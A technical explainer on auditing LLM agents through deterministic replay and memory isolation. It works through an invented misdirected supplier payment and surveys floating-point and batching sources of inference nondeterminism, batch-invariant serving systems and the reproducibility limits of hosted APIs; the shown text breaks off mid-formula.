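# Deterministic replay and memory isolation for LLM agents

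## How an LLM agent runs and what an audit asks of it

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses actions, ordinary code carries them out, and the model reads the results before choosing again. The same agent given the same task often behaves differently the second time, which makes it harder to find out afterwards what it did. Engineers can address this with deterministic replay, in which they record a run as it happens and later re-execute the agent's code with the recorded answers in place of live ones. Many agents also keep notes between tasks, so a task in March can change what the agent does in June. Memory isolation addresses this with rules, enforced outside the model, on which tasks, users and sources may write or read which notes.

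In an invented example, a mid-sized company runs an accounts-payable agent that reads emails from suppliers, checks invoices against purchase orders, makes payments through the bank's interface and keeps notes between tasks. The agent pays an invoice for €18,400 from a supplier called Hallam Paper. The invoice is genuine and the amount is right, but the money goes to an account ending in 9026 instead of Hallam's account, which ends in 4471. The company brings in an auditor to find out why.

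### From tokens to actions

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens. OpenAI, in *Advanced usage*, gives the example of "ChatGPT is great!", which its software splits into six tokens. For each next position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, or un-normalized log-probabilities: a higher logit means a likelier token, but the scores do not yet add up to one. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities,

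$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the output can stray from the likeliest token. Suppose only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 1. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At $T=0.5$ they are 88% and 12%, and at $T=2$ they are 62% and 38%. As $T$ approaches zero the top token takes all the probability, and software usually treats a setting of exactly zero as an instruction to pick the top token without any draw.

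At temperatures above zero, the software picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities. The random numbers come from a deterministic generator that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed produces the same series of numbers.

Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the seed does not guarantee that a hosted model will repeat its output. Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. OpenAI offers only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs for a fixed seed, and returns a code, the system fingerprint, so that customers can notice when the company has changed something on its side. Microsoft's *reproducible output* guide reports that replies still vary when seed and fingerprint both match. Part of the cause is the way servers process many customers' requests together. Some of these controls are also disappearing.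 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings. According to Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, so an auditor cannot request temperature zero for those models.

An agent runs this token-by-token generation in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the accounts-payable agent would work the same way. The agent's code assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the task. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as looking up Hallam's invoice. If the model requests a tool call, the code performs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries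 the model again, repeating this until a reply requests no tool. Because the model only outputs text, the code carries out every interaction with the bank.

An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from first input to last action. Its trajectory is the ordered record of model outputs, tool calls and tool results.

A model's context is the text it receives in a given query, and the context window is the most text it can hold, counted in tokens. Bolin explains that Codex sends stateless requests. The server does not rely on anything kept from the previous request, so the code sends the whole history again at every step. This helps auditors, because a saved copy of a request contains all the task information the model was given, though some of it may be unreadable. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation.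 This step is called compaction, and one of the items is an encrypted block that the company running the agent cannot read.

### One step as a formula

In conventional software a processing step has a simple form, which Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write as $s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$: the same state and the same input give the same next state. They point out that the assumption does not carry over to a step that calls an LLM. Adding a term for chance repairs the formula:

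$$s_{k+1} = f(s_k, x_k, \varepsilon_k)$$

Here $s_k$ is everything the agent carries into step $k$, including its context, files and stored notes. The input $x_k$ is whatever arrives from outside during the step, such as an email, the bank's response or the time of day. The chance factors $\varepsilon_k$ are the random draws and the small numerical differences that arise on the model's servers. The function $f$ is the model, the agent's code and their settings. Reproducing a run with the same $f$ requires fixing or recording $s_k$, $x_k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ at every step, because each new state feeds into the next.

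Nobody outside the provider can record $\varepsilon_k$ for a hosted model, because the customer sees neither the random draws nor the arithmetic. But replay depends only on the fact that this randomness reaches the agent's code through the returned tokens alone, so it can give the code a saved reply as input, whatever produced it.

The other terms can also differ in a replay, sometimes without warning. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that work only in the customer account that produced them or in a linked one. If another account sends such a block, Anthropic removes it before the model receives it, and the request still succeeds. An outside auditor who resubmits the company's saved conversation from a different account is therefore testing the model with an $s_k$ that lacks the original reasoning, and learns this only by asking for a list of dropped blocks. The model $f$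 may also no longer be available. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page lists an announced shutdown date of December 11, 2026 for GPT-5 and o3. If the accounts-payable agent ran on GPT-5, an auditor could not query that model through OpenAI's service the following spring.

### What the auditor wants to know

There are four separate questions about the Hallam payment:

1. What happened? Which emails did the agent read, which tools did it call and with what arguments, and what came back?
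2. Why did it happen? Which email, tool result or stored note led to 9026 in place of 4471?
3. How often would it happen again if the agent faced the same task?
4. Did the model and code that the company has declared actually produce this run?

Answering even the plain factual question depends on how much the recorder kept. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes several levels for comparing runs: the final decision, the set of tools used, their order, their arguments and their results. A log of tool names alone would be nearly useless for the Hallam case, because the account number is in the arguments, and a correct payment and a misdirected one can use the same tools in the same order. Khatchadourian's own logs also do not distinguish decisions the model gave from default labels, which the software filled in whenever it could not extract a valid decision from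 the model's text.

An audit can ask why a result was accepted or, more broadly, why the model produced it. Mandl and colleagues address the first question. They propose recording each run's starting state, the path taken, the results of the checks and the state the process finally accepted, so that an audit can reconstruct why a result was accepted without running the model again. Their example is a programming agent that adds validation of IBANs (international bank account numbers) to a payment system, and whose work must pass seven conditions fixed in advance. A similar record for the Hallam payment might show that the amount matched the purchase order and fell under the approval limit, which would explain why the company's controls let the payment through. It would not explain why the model wrote 9026. To find that out, an auditor has to change something, such as removing one email, and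 see whether the account number changes.

Measuring how often an outcome occurs requires repeated trials and a prior decision about what counts as the same outcome. Mandl and colleagues compare only the properties that matter downstream and call two results equivalent when those properties match. For a payment, they would compare the payee's account, the amount and the date, and ignore the wording of the agent's covering note. They want the properties listed before the run, so that nobody decides what was relevant after seeing the result. In practice, the measured agreement can depend heavily on what is compared. Khatchadourian examined existing records of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, which had handled 50 synthetic data-quality cases three times each. The recorded decision was the same in all three trials for 84% of the cases, but the ordered sequence of tool names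 was the same for only 26%. In one case, a record with a negative trade price, all three trials ended in "quarantine", but only one included a call to escalate the problem to a human. "Quarantine" was also the default label for unreadable answers, so the 84% may somewhat overstate the model's consistency. With the smaller model GPT-OSS 20B, three cases in a separate set about suspicious transactions showed the opposite pattern, with the same tool sequence across trials but different decisions.

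A few trials provide little evidence about rare failures. If an agent pays the wrong account in one run out of ten, the chance that ten independent trials all come out right is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about thirty trials.

An audit should check the declared model and code because records of settings can be wrong by accident. In the same experiments, the logs for the Anthropic models listed a temperature of zero, but the requests omitted the temperature and so ran at the provider's default. The logs recorded the intended setting, so an auditor relying on them would have had the wrong $f$.

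### Rerun and replay

In a rerun, the agent performs the same task again with new calls to the model and tools. A replay re-executes the agent's code with recorded answers in place of some or all of the live calls. Usage varies. Khatchadourian applies "replay" to any repeated execution under stated conditions, but makes much the same distinction between a live rerun and a controlled replay with frozen tool responses, and notes that the two designs are suited to different questions.

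In a rerun of the Hallam task, the model generates new tokens, the mailbox has today's contents, and the bank tool sends another €18,400 unless someone has replaced it with a dummy. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats a prompt sent again next month as "a new experiment", which seems right. Many reruns against a frozen copy of the mailbox would let the auditor estimate how often the agent goes wrong under those conditions. They cannot establish what the agent did on that Tuesday, because a rerun may pay the correct account even though the original payment went to 9026.

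A replay takes every answer from the recording, so it calls no model and moves no money. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes one way to do this. The system saves each model and tool response under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the request, and returns the saved response when the code issues a request with the same hash during replay. The auditor can then step through the code and inspect every intermediate state, including ones that nobody thought to log. A strict mode also catches code that depends on something outside the recording. For example, a component that reads the system clock passes the permissive mode but fails the strict one. The paper calls a successful strict replay a proof that the run is reproducible. This is true of the code given the recorded answers, but it does not show that the model would give the same answers again. The recorded reply contains the digits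 9026, so every replay will direct the payment to 9026, and the auditor will not learn how likely the model was to produce those digits.

Replay also breaks easily when the auditor changes something in the original run. If the auditor deletes the suspicious email, the next request differs from the recorded one, so no saved answer fits it. Khatchadourian makes the same point about canned tool responses, which are not enough if the agent makes a new request. The auditor needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls, and letting the model answer them live reintroduces the chance factors.

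### Memory within a run and between runs

An agent's context is lost when a run ends unless the agent's code saves part of it. The accounts-payable agent saves its notes in a memory store, which is a database or set of files that keeps entries between runs. The agent's code can then copy entries from the store into the context of a later task.

The usual terms for what such entries contain come from psychology. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) adopts the psychologist Endel Tulving's distinction between episodic memory, which is memory of particular events one took part in, and semantic memory, which is memory of facts. Taxonomies often add procedural memory, which is knowing how to do something. The agent's notes could include all three. "On May 12 I paid Hallam's April invoice after the office manager confirmed it" is episodic, "Hallam's terms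 are 30 days" is semantic, and a saved routine for matching invoices to purchase orders is procedural.

For an LLM agent, episodic memory means stored records of particular past events that the agent took part in and that can be retrieved in later tasks. DeChant notes a standard from animal research under which episodic memory combines what happened, when and where, and a stored record of a past payment can meet it. This standard is more modest than Tulving's description of remembering an episode as conscious "mental time travel", which some psychologists and philosophers conclude only humans do. An audit doesn't need to settle that dispute or decide whether the agent experiences anything.

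DeChant thinks that giving the model its entire history every time is unlikely to replace a separate store, because reprocessing the whole history at each step is inefficient, an agent that operates for decades will outgrow any context window, and models have tended to perform worse on very long inputs. The efficiency argument has since weakened, because providers now reuse computation when a new prompt begins exactly as an earlier one did. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading the saved portion with Claude Fable 5.2, against $8 for new input. The same model accepts a million tokens of context by default, or about 3.5 million characters at Anthropic's rough figure of 3.5 English characters per token. An agent processing invoices for a busy accounts department will still eventually fill that window.

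In the step formula, the memory store is part of $s_0$, the state in which a run begins. The Hallam auditor therefore needs the notes as they stood on Tuesday morning, before the agent opened its first email. A copy made on Friday may include later additions and lack entries the agent has since overwritten. If one of the Tuesday notes gives Hallam's account as 9026, the auditor also needs the record of the earlier run in which the agent wrote it.

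## Why model servers vary, and how to make them deterministic

Even if the auditor restores the emails and notes as they stood on Tuesday morning, sets the temperature to zero and sends the model exactly the prompt it received then, the reply may still name a different account. Temperature zero removes the random draw, so the only chance factor left in $\varepsilon_k$ is the arithmetic on the model's servers.

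### From rounding to a different account

Models store their numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation: a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent. Each addition rounds its result to fit, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme case:

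$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

On the left, rounding removes the 0.1 when it is added to a much larger number. The company also added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different results.

A model computes each logit from many long sums, and its servers do not always add in the same order. The work runs on graphics processors (GPUs) in small programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the kernels divide the work differently depending on the batch's size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. For one request, the kernel splits the sum between two processor cores to keep both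 busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. For four requests, each core can take whole requests and add from left to right, $((a+b)+c)+d$.

In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, let $a=1000$ and $b=c=d=4$. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding. Adding in pairs, as $(a+b)+(c+d)$, gives $1000+8$, which rounds to 1,010. A customer who sends the same numbers twice can therefore get different results, because the number of other customers changes how the server groups the sum.

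Such errors are usually too small to change the model's choice of token, but they can decide between two tokens that are almost tied. Suppose an old email in the Hallam prompt gives the account ending in 4471, a newer one gives 9026, and each number is a single token. On Tuesday the model computes a logit of 18.125 for 4471 and 18.25 for 9026. When the auditor reruns the task, the server is less busy, the kernels add in a different order, and the two logits are swapped. At temperature zero the payment goes to the other account, although the probability of 9026 at $T=1$ has only fallen from 53% to 47%. A fixed seed does not prevent this either. If the software picks 4471 whenever its random draw is below that token's probability, a draw of 0.50 selects 9026 on Tuesday and 4471 in the rerun.

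*BLOCKLOCK* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a flip of this kind in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. At the 280th step of the model's reply, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which swapped the rank of two tokens. This was the smallest possible change in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format used in the experiments, because neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

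Once one token differs, the model continues from different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compares 350 replies of 512 tokens from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, generated one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two versions of a reply often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most matched for few if any tokens before differing again.

When a model's wording changes, the substance of its answer often stays the same. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through the model Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load. The text changed with the load on 790 problems, and the answer changed on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so the benchmark score alone would barely have revealed these changes. Qi and colleagues found that running a query in a different batch can also change tool calls,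 altering the generated function call in 2 of the 188 queries they tested. A rate of about 1% would matter for an agent that makes thousands of payments, although perhaps few of those changes would involve the account number.

### Why thread timing is not the usual cause

A common explanation for this variation is that a GPU runs thousands of threads in parallel. If each thread adds its number to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on the order in which the threads finish, so the same input can give different results on two runs.

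Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some kernels behave this way but rejects that explanation for LLM servers. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns the same bits each time, even though its threads run in parallel. The kernels that generate text rarely need a shared total, because there are usually enough separate sums for each core to have its own, and a kernel that does split a sum can combine the parts in a set order. A server that receives exactly the same batch twice will therefore produce the same output. But customers do not control the batch, which depends on who else is using the server, and the server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's output bits do not depend on the other requests processed with it. The same problem arises on CPUs and Google's TPUs.

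The company gave Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 distinct replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The replies were all identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is good evidence about the cause, since replacing the kernels removed the variation, but one prompt on one model cannot show how much replies vary in general.

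The account has at least one exception, the flip from 24.625 to 24.5, which happened with no other request in the batch. Qi and colleagues were running Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia H100 GPU with the default attention routine from Nvidia's cuDNN library, and repeated runs of one prompt gave different replies. When they switched that routine off, the logits matched bit for bit. They did not trace the mechanism inside the routine, so thread timing may play a part. Anyone who sets up a deterministic server should first check that it gives the same output each time a single request is run alone.

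### One order of addition for every batch

The direct fix is to make each kernel add a request's numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Only three kinds of operation in a standard model involve long sums within a request, and Thinking Machines Lab rewrote all three.

RMSNorm is a step that rescales the list of numbers representing a token:

$$y_i = w_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

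Here the $x_i$ are the token's numbers and the $w_i$ are weights from training. The result can depend on the order in which the terms under the root are added. When the batch has many tokens, each core processes whole tokens, so the order never changes. When it has only a few, a fast kernel splits a token's sum among the idle cores, which changes the order. The simplest fix is never to split the sum, but this leaves some cores idle in small batches.

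Matrix multiplication produces each output number by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products. Kernels calculate the output in rectangular tiles, but for small batches they switch to other tile sizes or instructions, or divide each sum among several cores. The fix is to compile one configuration and use it for every batch size. In the company's own measurement, this ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger loss with the same kernels on a matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, where peak throughput fell from 527 to 194 trillion operations per second. They attribute the gap to hardware features and splitting techniques that Nvidia's library uses and these kernels do not.

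Attention is harder to make batch-invariant. It combines information from all the earlier tokens in the context, and the server stores the intermediate results for those tokens, called keys and values, in a KV cache. Some kernels sum over cached tokens and new tokens separately. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 cached tokens take three blocks and 48 new tokens take two. The same 128 tokens processed together take four blocks, which groups the additions differently. The batch-invariant version writes the new keys and values into the cache before it adds anything, so the layout is always the same.

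When the history is long, the kernel also has to split the sum, or most of the GPU would sit idle. Standard kernels divide the history evenly into as many parts as it takes to fill the GPU, so 1,000 cached tokens might become four parts of 250 or two parts of 500. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of each part instead. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

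The new kernels slowed generation. Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each with normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. The widely used open-source serving engines vLLM and SGLang have since added deterministic modes based on this approach. SGLang's mode applies to the whole server. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, only one of which needed a reproducible reply, the mode cut the server's output from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

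### Checking the output and repairing it

Gond and colleagues designed LLM-42 to add overhead only to requests that need determinism. It relies on a weaker property than batch invariance. For a batch of a given shape, most standard kernels add numbers in the same order at every position, so a request gets the same result regardless of its position or what the other requests contain. These kernels will therefore repeat a calculation exactly if its shape stays the same.

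Servers handle a request in two stages. During prefill the server processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first output token. During decode it generates the remaining tokens one by one. LLM-42 avoids arbitrary batching in prefill, which makes the first token, $T_0$, reproducible. It then decodes at full speed in whatever batch is available, and checks the result in windows of fixed size. With a window of four tokens, the process runs as follows:

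1. The server quickly generates three provisional tokens, $T_1'$, $T_2'$ and $T_3'$.
2. It feeds $T_0$, $T_1'$, $T_2'$ and $T_3'$ through the same model in one pass of fixed shape, which yields the reference tokens $T_1$ to $T_4$.
3. If the three provisional tokens match, the server releases them along with $T_4$.
4. If $T_2'$ differs from $T_2$, the server releases $T_1'$ and $T_2$, discards $T_3'$ and resumes decoding after $T_2$.
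5. In either case it overwrites the window's keys and values with those from the checking pass, because small errors in the cache could change later tokens.

Every check produces at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck. The operator of the accounts-payable agent could request determinism for payment decisions and leave it off for drafting emails. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, about 2% below normal operation.

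The share of tokens that must be recomputed is less settled. When Gond and colleagues processed requests in bulk and made every one deterministic, they had to recompute between 0% and 11% of tokens, depending on the workload. In a separate test with live traffic, the share rose from about 7% with windows of 32 to 46% with windows of 256. Both tests used Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues, who built a competing system, measured rejection rates of 18% for Qwen3-8B and 45% for Qwen3-30B-A3B with windows of 64. The latter is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a tiny numerical change can send a token to different sub-networks and so produce a much larger difference. If they are right, verification will require a lot of recomputation for many large models, since this design is common among them.

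### Keeping the shape of the batch fixed

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids checking by controlling the shape of every calculation in advance. It prefills each prompt alone. In decode, it always runs a batch of the same size, for example 256 slots, and fills unused slots with padding. It also ties the random-number series to the request, so the request draws the same numbers even if it moves to another slot. The argument for determinism is that two runs of a request start from the same state after prefill, and each decode step then has the same shape and random number, so it produces the same token and next state.

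In one decode step with 32 requests, ordinary kernels took 19.4 milliseconds, batch-invariant kernels took 88.4 and CoRun took 32.6. Across several workloads, CoRun generated 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It does worse in light traffic. With one active request and more than 64 slots, it is slower than the batch-invariant mode because nearly all of its work is padding.

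The determinism test used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight output tokens, while the Feynman replies took 103 tokens to diverge. But the test also compared the exact log-probability of each chosen token, which can expose a numerical difference long before a word changes.

BlockLock, by Qi and colleagues, lets several prompts share prefill. It sorts prompts into length classes, gives each a row of fixed width and keeps the number of rows constant, so other customers' prompts can change without affecting the shape of the batch. A variant packs everything into one long sequence with the protected request at the end and decodes only that request, which would suit an auditor who needs a single reply. Qi and colleagues repeated requests alongside different prompts and compared 60,120 pairs of replies. The replies were identical in 53% of pairs with ordinary batching and in every pair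 with both versions of BlockLock. The version with rows took 5% to 7% longer than standard vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long. The guarantee holds only if the batch size stays the same, so a company that recorded a run in batches of four could not reproduce it bit for bit in batches of eight.

### Pinning the choice of kernel

Xin and colleagues start from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant when used with fixed settings. The variation enters because the serving engine looks at the batch and switches between kernels, or between settings of one kernel. Their system, Detent, published in November 2026, keeps the fast kernels and fixes the choice. Its logic is

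$$\text{batch-invariant kernels} \;\land\; \text{batch-invariant selection} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{batch-invariant output}$$

as long as each request's output depends mathematically only on its own input.

The engineer writes the selection rules as a small program. Detent turns this program into a graph of which values depend on which others, then finds the smallest set of values that, when fixed, blocks every path from the batch to the choice of kernel. For attention on Llama-3.1-70B, fixing three of the graph's 8,076 values is enough. Detent then tests different fixed values on sample traffic and keeps the fastest combination.

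On Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal latency per output token, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times. Much of the earlier slowdown therefore came from using one conservative kernel per operation, which batch invariance does not require. Detent needs to be tuned for its traffic to run this fast. On one workload, it took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for a different kind of traffic as with the right ones. Retuning can also change the replies, because the new settings may add numbers in a different order, so reproducing a run requires saving its settings.

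### A definition, and a test of the deterministic modes

The other requests in a batch are only one of the things that vary on a server. The engine may process a long prompt whole or in chunks. It may also find the beginning of a prompt in its cache, or have deleted it and need to compute it again. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, offer a definition that covers all of this. Fix a configuration $W$, which includes the model's weights, the number format, and every aspect of the hardware and software that affects the results. For a request $r$ in an execution $T$ of the server, let $\mathrm{view}_r(T)$ be the ordered list of the logits and tokens that the server produced for that request. The system is deterministic if, for any two executions under $W$ and any two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state (such as the seed),

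$$\mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathrm{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \mathrm{view}_{r_1}(T_1)$$

where $\preceq$ means that one list is the beginning of the other. The definition allows for one execution stopping earlier. Up to that point, every bit of every logit must agree.

Qin and colleagues then tested vLLM and SGLang against this standard, using Llama3.1-8B and Google's Gemma3-4B on one Nvidia H200 GPU. Each table entry gives the number of comparisons in which all the logits matched bit for bit. "Batch" compares a prompt run alone and in different batches, and "chunks" compares prompts processed whole and in pieces. "Read or written" compares logits computed as the model wrote a reply with logits computed when it later read the same text in a prompt. "Cache" compares cached with fresh prompts. FA3 and Triton are two sets of attention kernels.

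| Model | Engine and mode | Batch | Chunks | Read or written | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | vLLM, default (FA3) | 177/296 | 49/90 | 53/384 | 3/14 |
| | vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| | vLLM, batch-invariant (Triton) | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| | SGLang, default (FA3) | 156/296 | 50/90 | 59/384 | 4/14 |
| | SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
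| | SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | 296/296 | 90/90 | 3/384 | 13/14 |
| | Vosti | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |
| Gemma3-4B | vLLM, default (FA3) | 70/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 3/14 |
| | vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | 193/296 | 0/90 | 5/384 | 11/14 |
| | vLLM, batch-invariant (Triton) | 242/296 | 0/90 | 192/384 | 13/14 |
| | SGLang, default (FA3) | 81/296 | 42/90 | 5/384 | 2/14 |
| | SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | 206/296 | 70/90 | 5/384 | 10/14 |
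| | SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | 256/296 | 70/90 | 3/384 | 9/14 |
| | Vosti | 296/296 | 90/90 | 384/384 | 14/14 |

On Llama, three of the four deterministic configurations matched in every test. On Gemma, all four failed every test, including the plain batch test they were designed for. One cause is local attention, in which the model looks back over only a limited stretch of recent text. The FA3 kernel decides whether to mask out older text by checking the longest history in the whole batch. That decision also affects how the kernel divides its sums, so one customer's long conversation can change the arithmetic for another customer's short one. SGLang's Triton kernels use different algorithms for prefill and decode, which explains why there were only 3 matches out of 384.

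These figures compare every bit of the logits, and most numerical differences don't change the chosen token, so Gemma's replies did not necessarily change in most of the tests. The figures are also consistent with Xin and colleagues' finding that both engines' deterministic modes were batch-invariant on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Whether such a mode works depends on the model, so an operator needs to test the exact combination in use. Other customers' sampling settings can also affect the output. With seeded random sampling, Xin and colleagues found that the output of SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests where one other request in the batch used a different sampling method.

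The table's right-hand columns matter a great deal for agents like Codex, which resend their whole history at every step and so rely heavily on the cache. Suppose the Hallam agent wrote a paragraph of reasoning at step 3 and chose the account at step 9. If the cache was intact, the server at step 9 reused the keys and values it had computed while generating that paragraph. If an auditor sends the same prompt a month later, the cache will be empty, and the server will compute the keys and values by processing the paragraph as input. On a server that is only batch-invariant, the two methods can give different logits.

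Qin and colleagues built a serving engine, also called Vosti, to meet their definition. It uses the same kernel settings regardless of load, and reuses a cached entry only after checking that the tokens before it match exactly. A machine-checked proof shows that every cached entry equals the value the server would compute from scratch. A separate tool proves that the kernels add in the same order in every case. The proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs on a single GPU and is slower than both engines' default modes and SGLang's deterministic mode.

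### What a fixed configuration leaves out

These guarantees apply to one configuration. A different type of GPU or a new version of the engine can use different kernels that add numbers in a different order. Splitting a model across eight GPUs instead of four can also change the order, although Xin and colleagues point to a method, TBIK, that makes those results match by using one fixed tree of additions. To reproduce the Hallam reply bit for bit on its own servers, the company would need the same model weights, engine version, GPU type, number of GPUs, kernel settings, number format and seed.

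In some designs, other requests in the batch affect more than the order of addition. Some 8-bit formats scale all the numbers in a batch by a common factor, so a large number in one request changes how coarsely the server rounds the numbers in another. Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each sub-network can accept, so one customer's tokens can take up capacity that another's would have used. Fixing the order of addition prevents neither effect. Xin and colleagues recommend separate or permanently fixed scales for 8-bit formats.

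Determinism also doesn't guarantee correctness. Qin and colleagues note that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition. If the Hallam prompt leads a deterministic server to write 9026, it will write 9026 every time it gets that exact prompt. To get a useful estimate of how often the error would recur, the auditor needs to vary the seed or the wording of the emails. A near-tie between two accounts suggests the agent could easily have chosen either, but a single deterministic reply hides it.

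### What the hosted services offer

A company that uses a model through a provider's API cannot install any of these systems, and the large providers do not promise identical output. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that replies have a small chance of differing even when the seed, settings and system fingerprint all match. Microsoft calls some variation "not uncommon" under the same conditions.

Choosing a model by name does not guarantee the same arithmetic either. According to OpenAI, the fingerprint changes whenever the company updates the numerical configuration of its servers, which may happen a few times a year. Customers cannot use an old fingerprint to request the earlier configuration.

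Like Anthropic's newest models, some other models offer fewer sampling controls. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the company now marks the seed as deprecated in one of its main interfaces. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, customers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on Amazon's cloud may set the temperature or top_p (which excludes unlikely tokens from the draw), but not both. NYU's *Effect of Temperature*, a guide for staff and students, states that reasoning models do not support the temperature setting.

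Bit-for-bit reruns are therefore realistic mainly for companies that run open-weight models on servers they control. If the Hallam agent used a hosted model, the auditor can resend the prompt but may get a different reply, so the only reliable evidence of what the model wrote on Tuesday is the reply that the agent's code saved at the time.

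## How small differences grow over an agent run

A deterministic server removes the chance factors $\varepsilon_k$, but a rerun can still differ from the original. The inputs $x_k$ come from outside the agent at every step, and the provider or the company may have changed the function $f$ since the first run. One early difference then alters what the model reads at every later step.

### Variation from outside the model

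Tools that read changing data are the most obvious source of differences between runs. A search of the Hallam mailbox returns a longer list a month later. The clock is another source. An agent told to pay invoices due within seven days selects different invoices on different dates, and even a timestamp in the prompt changes the tokens the model reads. The agent's code may also draw random numbers, such as to choose which past invoices to show the model as examples. Notes that earlier runs left in the memory store can also make runs differ.

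Timing can change a run even when the data stay the same. Suppose the bank's interface takes 31 seconds to respond and the agent's code times out after 30. The model then receives an error message instead of a confirmation, and may request the payment again even though the bank has already made it. When an agent makes several calls in parallel, its code may add the results to the prompt in the order they arrive, so a slow connection can change the order of two documents. Reports from subagents, which are further model loops that each handle part of the task, can change order in the same way.

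The machine that runs the agent's tools also affects results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of the same Claude model and agent code on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six levels of computing resources. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate was six percentage points higher without limits, partly because the agent could install large software packages that would otherwise have exhausted the memory. Anthropic has also seen success rates change with the time of day but has not measured that effect.

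A provider can also change $f$ without telling the customer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming agent in March and April 2026:

- The company lowered the default reasoning effort, and told users so.
- It meant to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn.
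- It added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, which in combination with other prompt changes made the agent worse at programming.

None of these changes affected the underlying API, so an auditor who checked only the model's name would have missed all three. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

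### The arithmetic of compounding

Take two runs of the same task, and say that a step matches if both runs make the same tool call with the same arguments and get the same result. The probability that all $n$ steps match is

$$P(\text{all match}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(\text{step } k \text{ matches} \mid \text{all earlier steps match})$$

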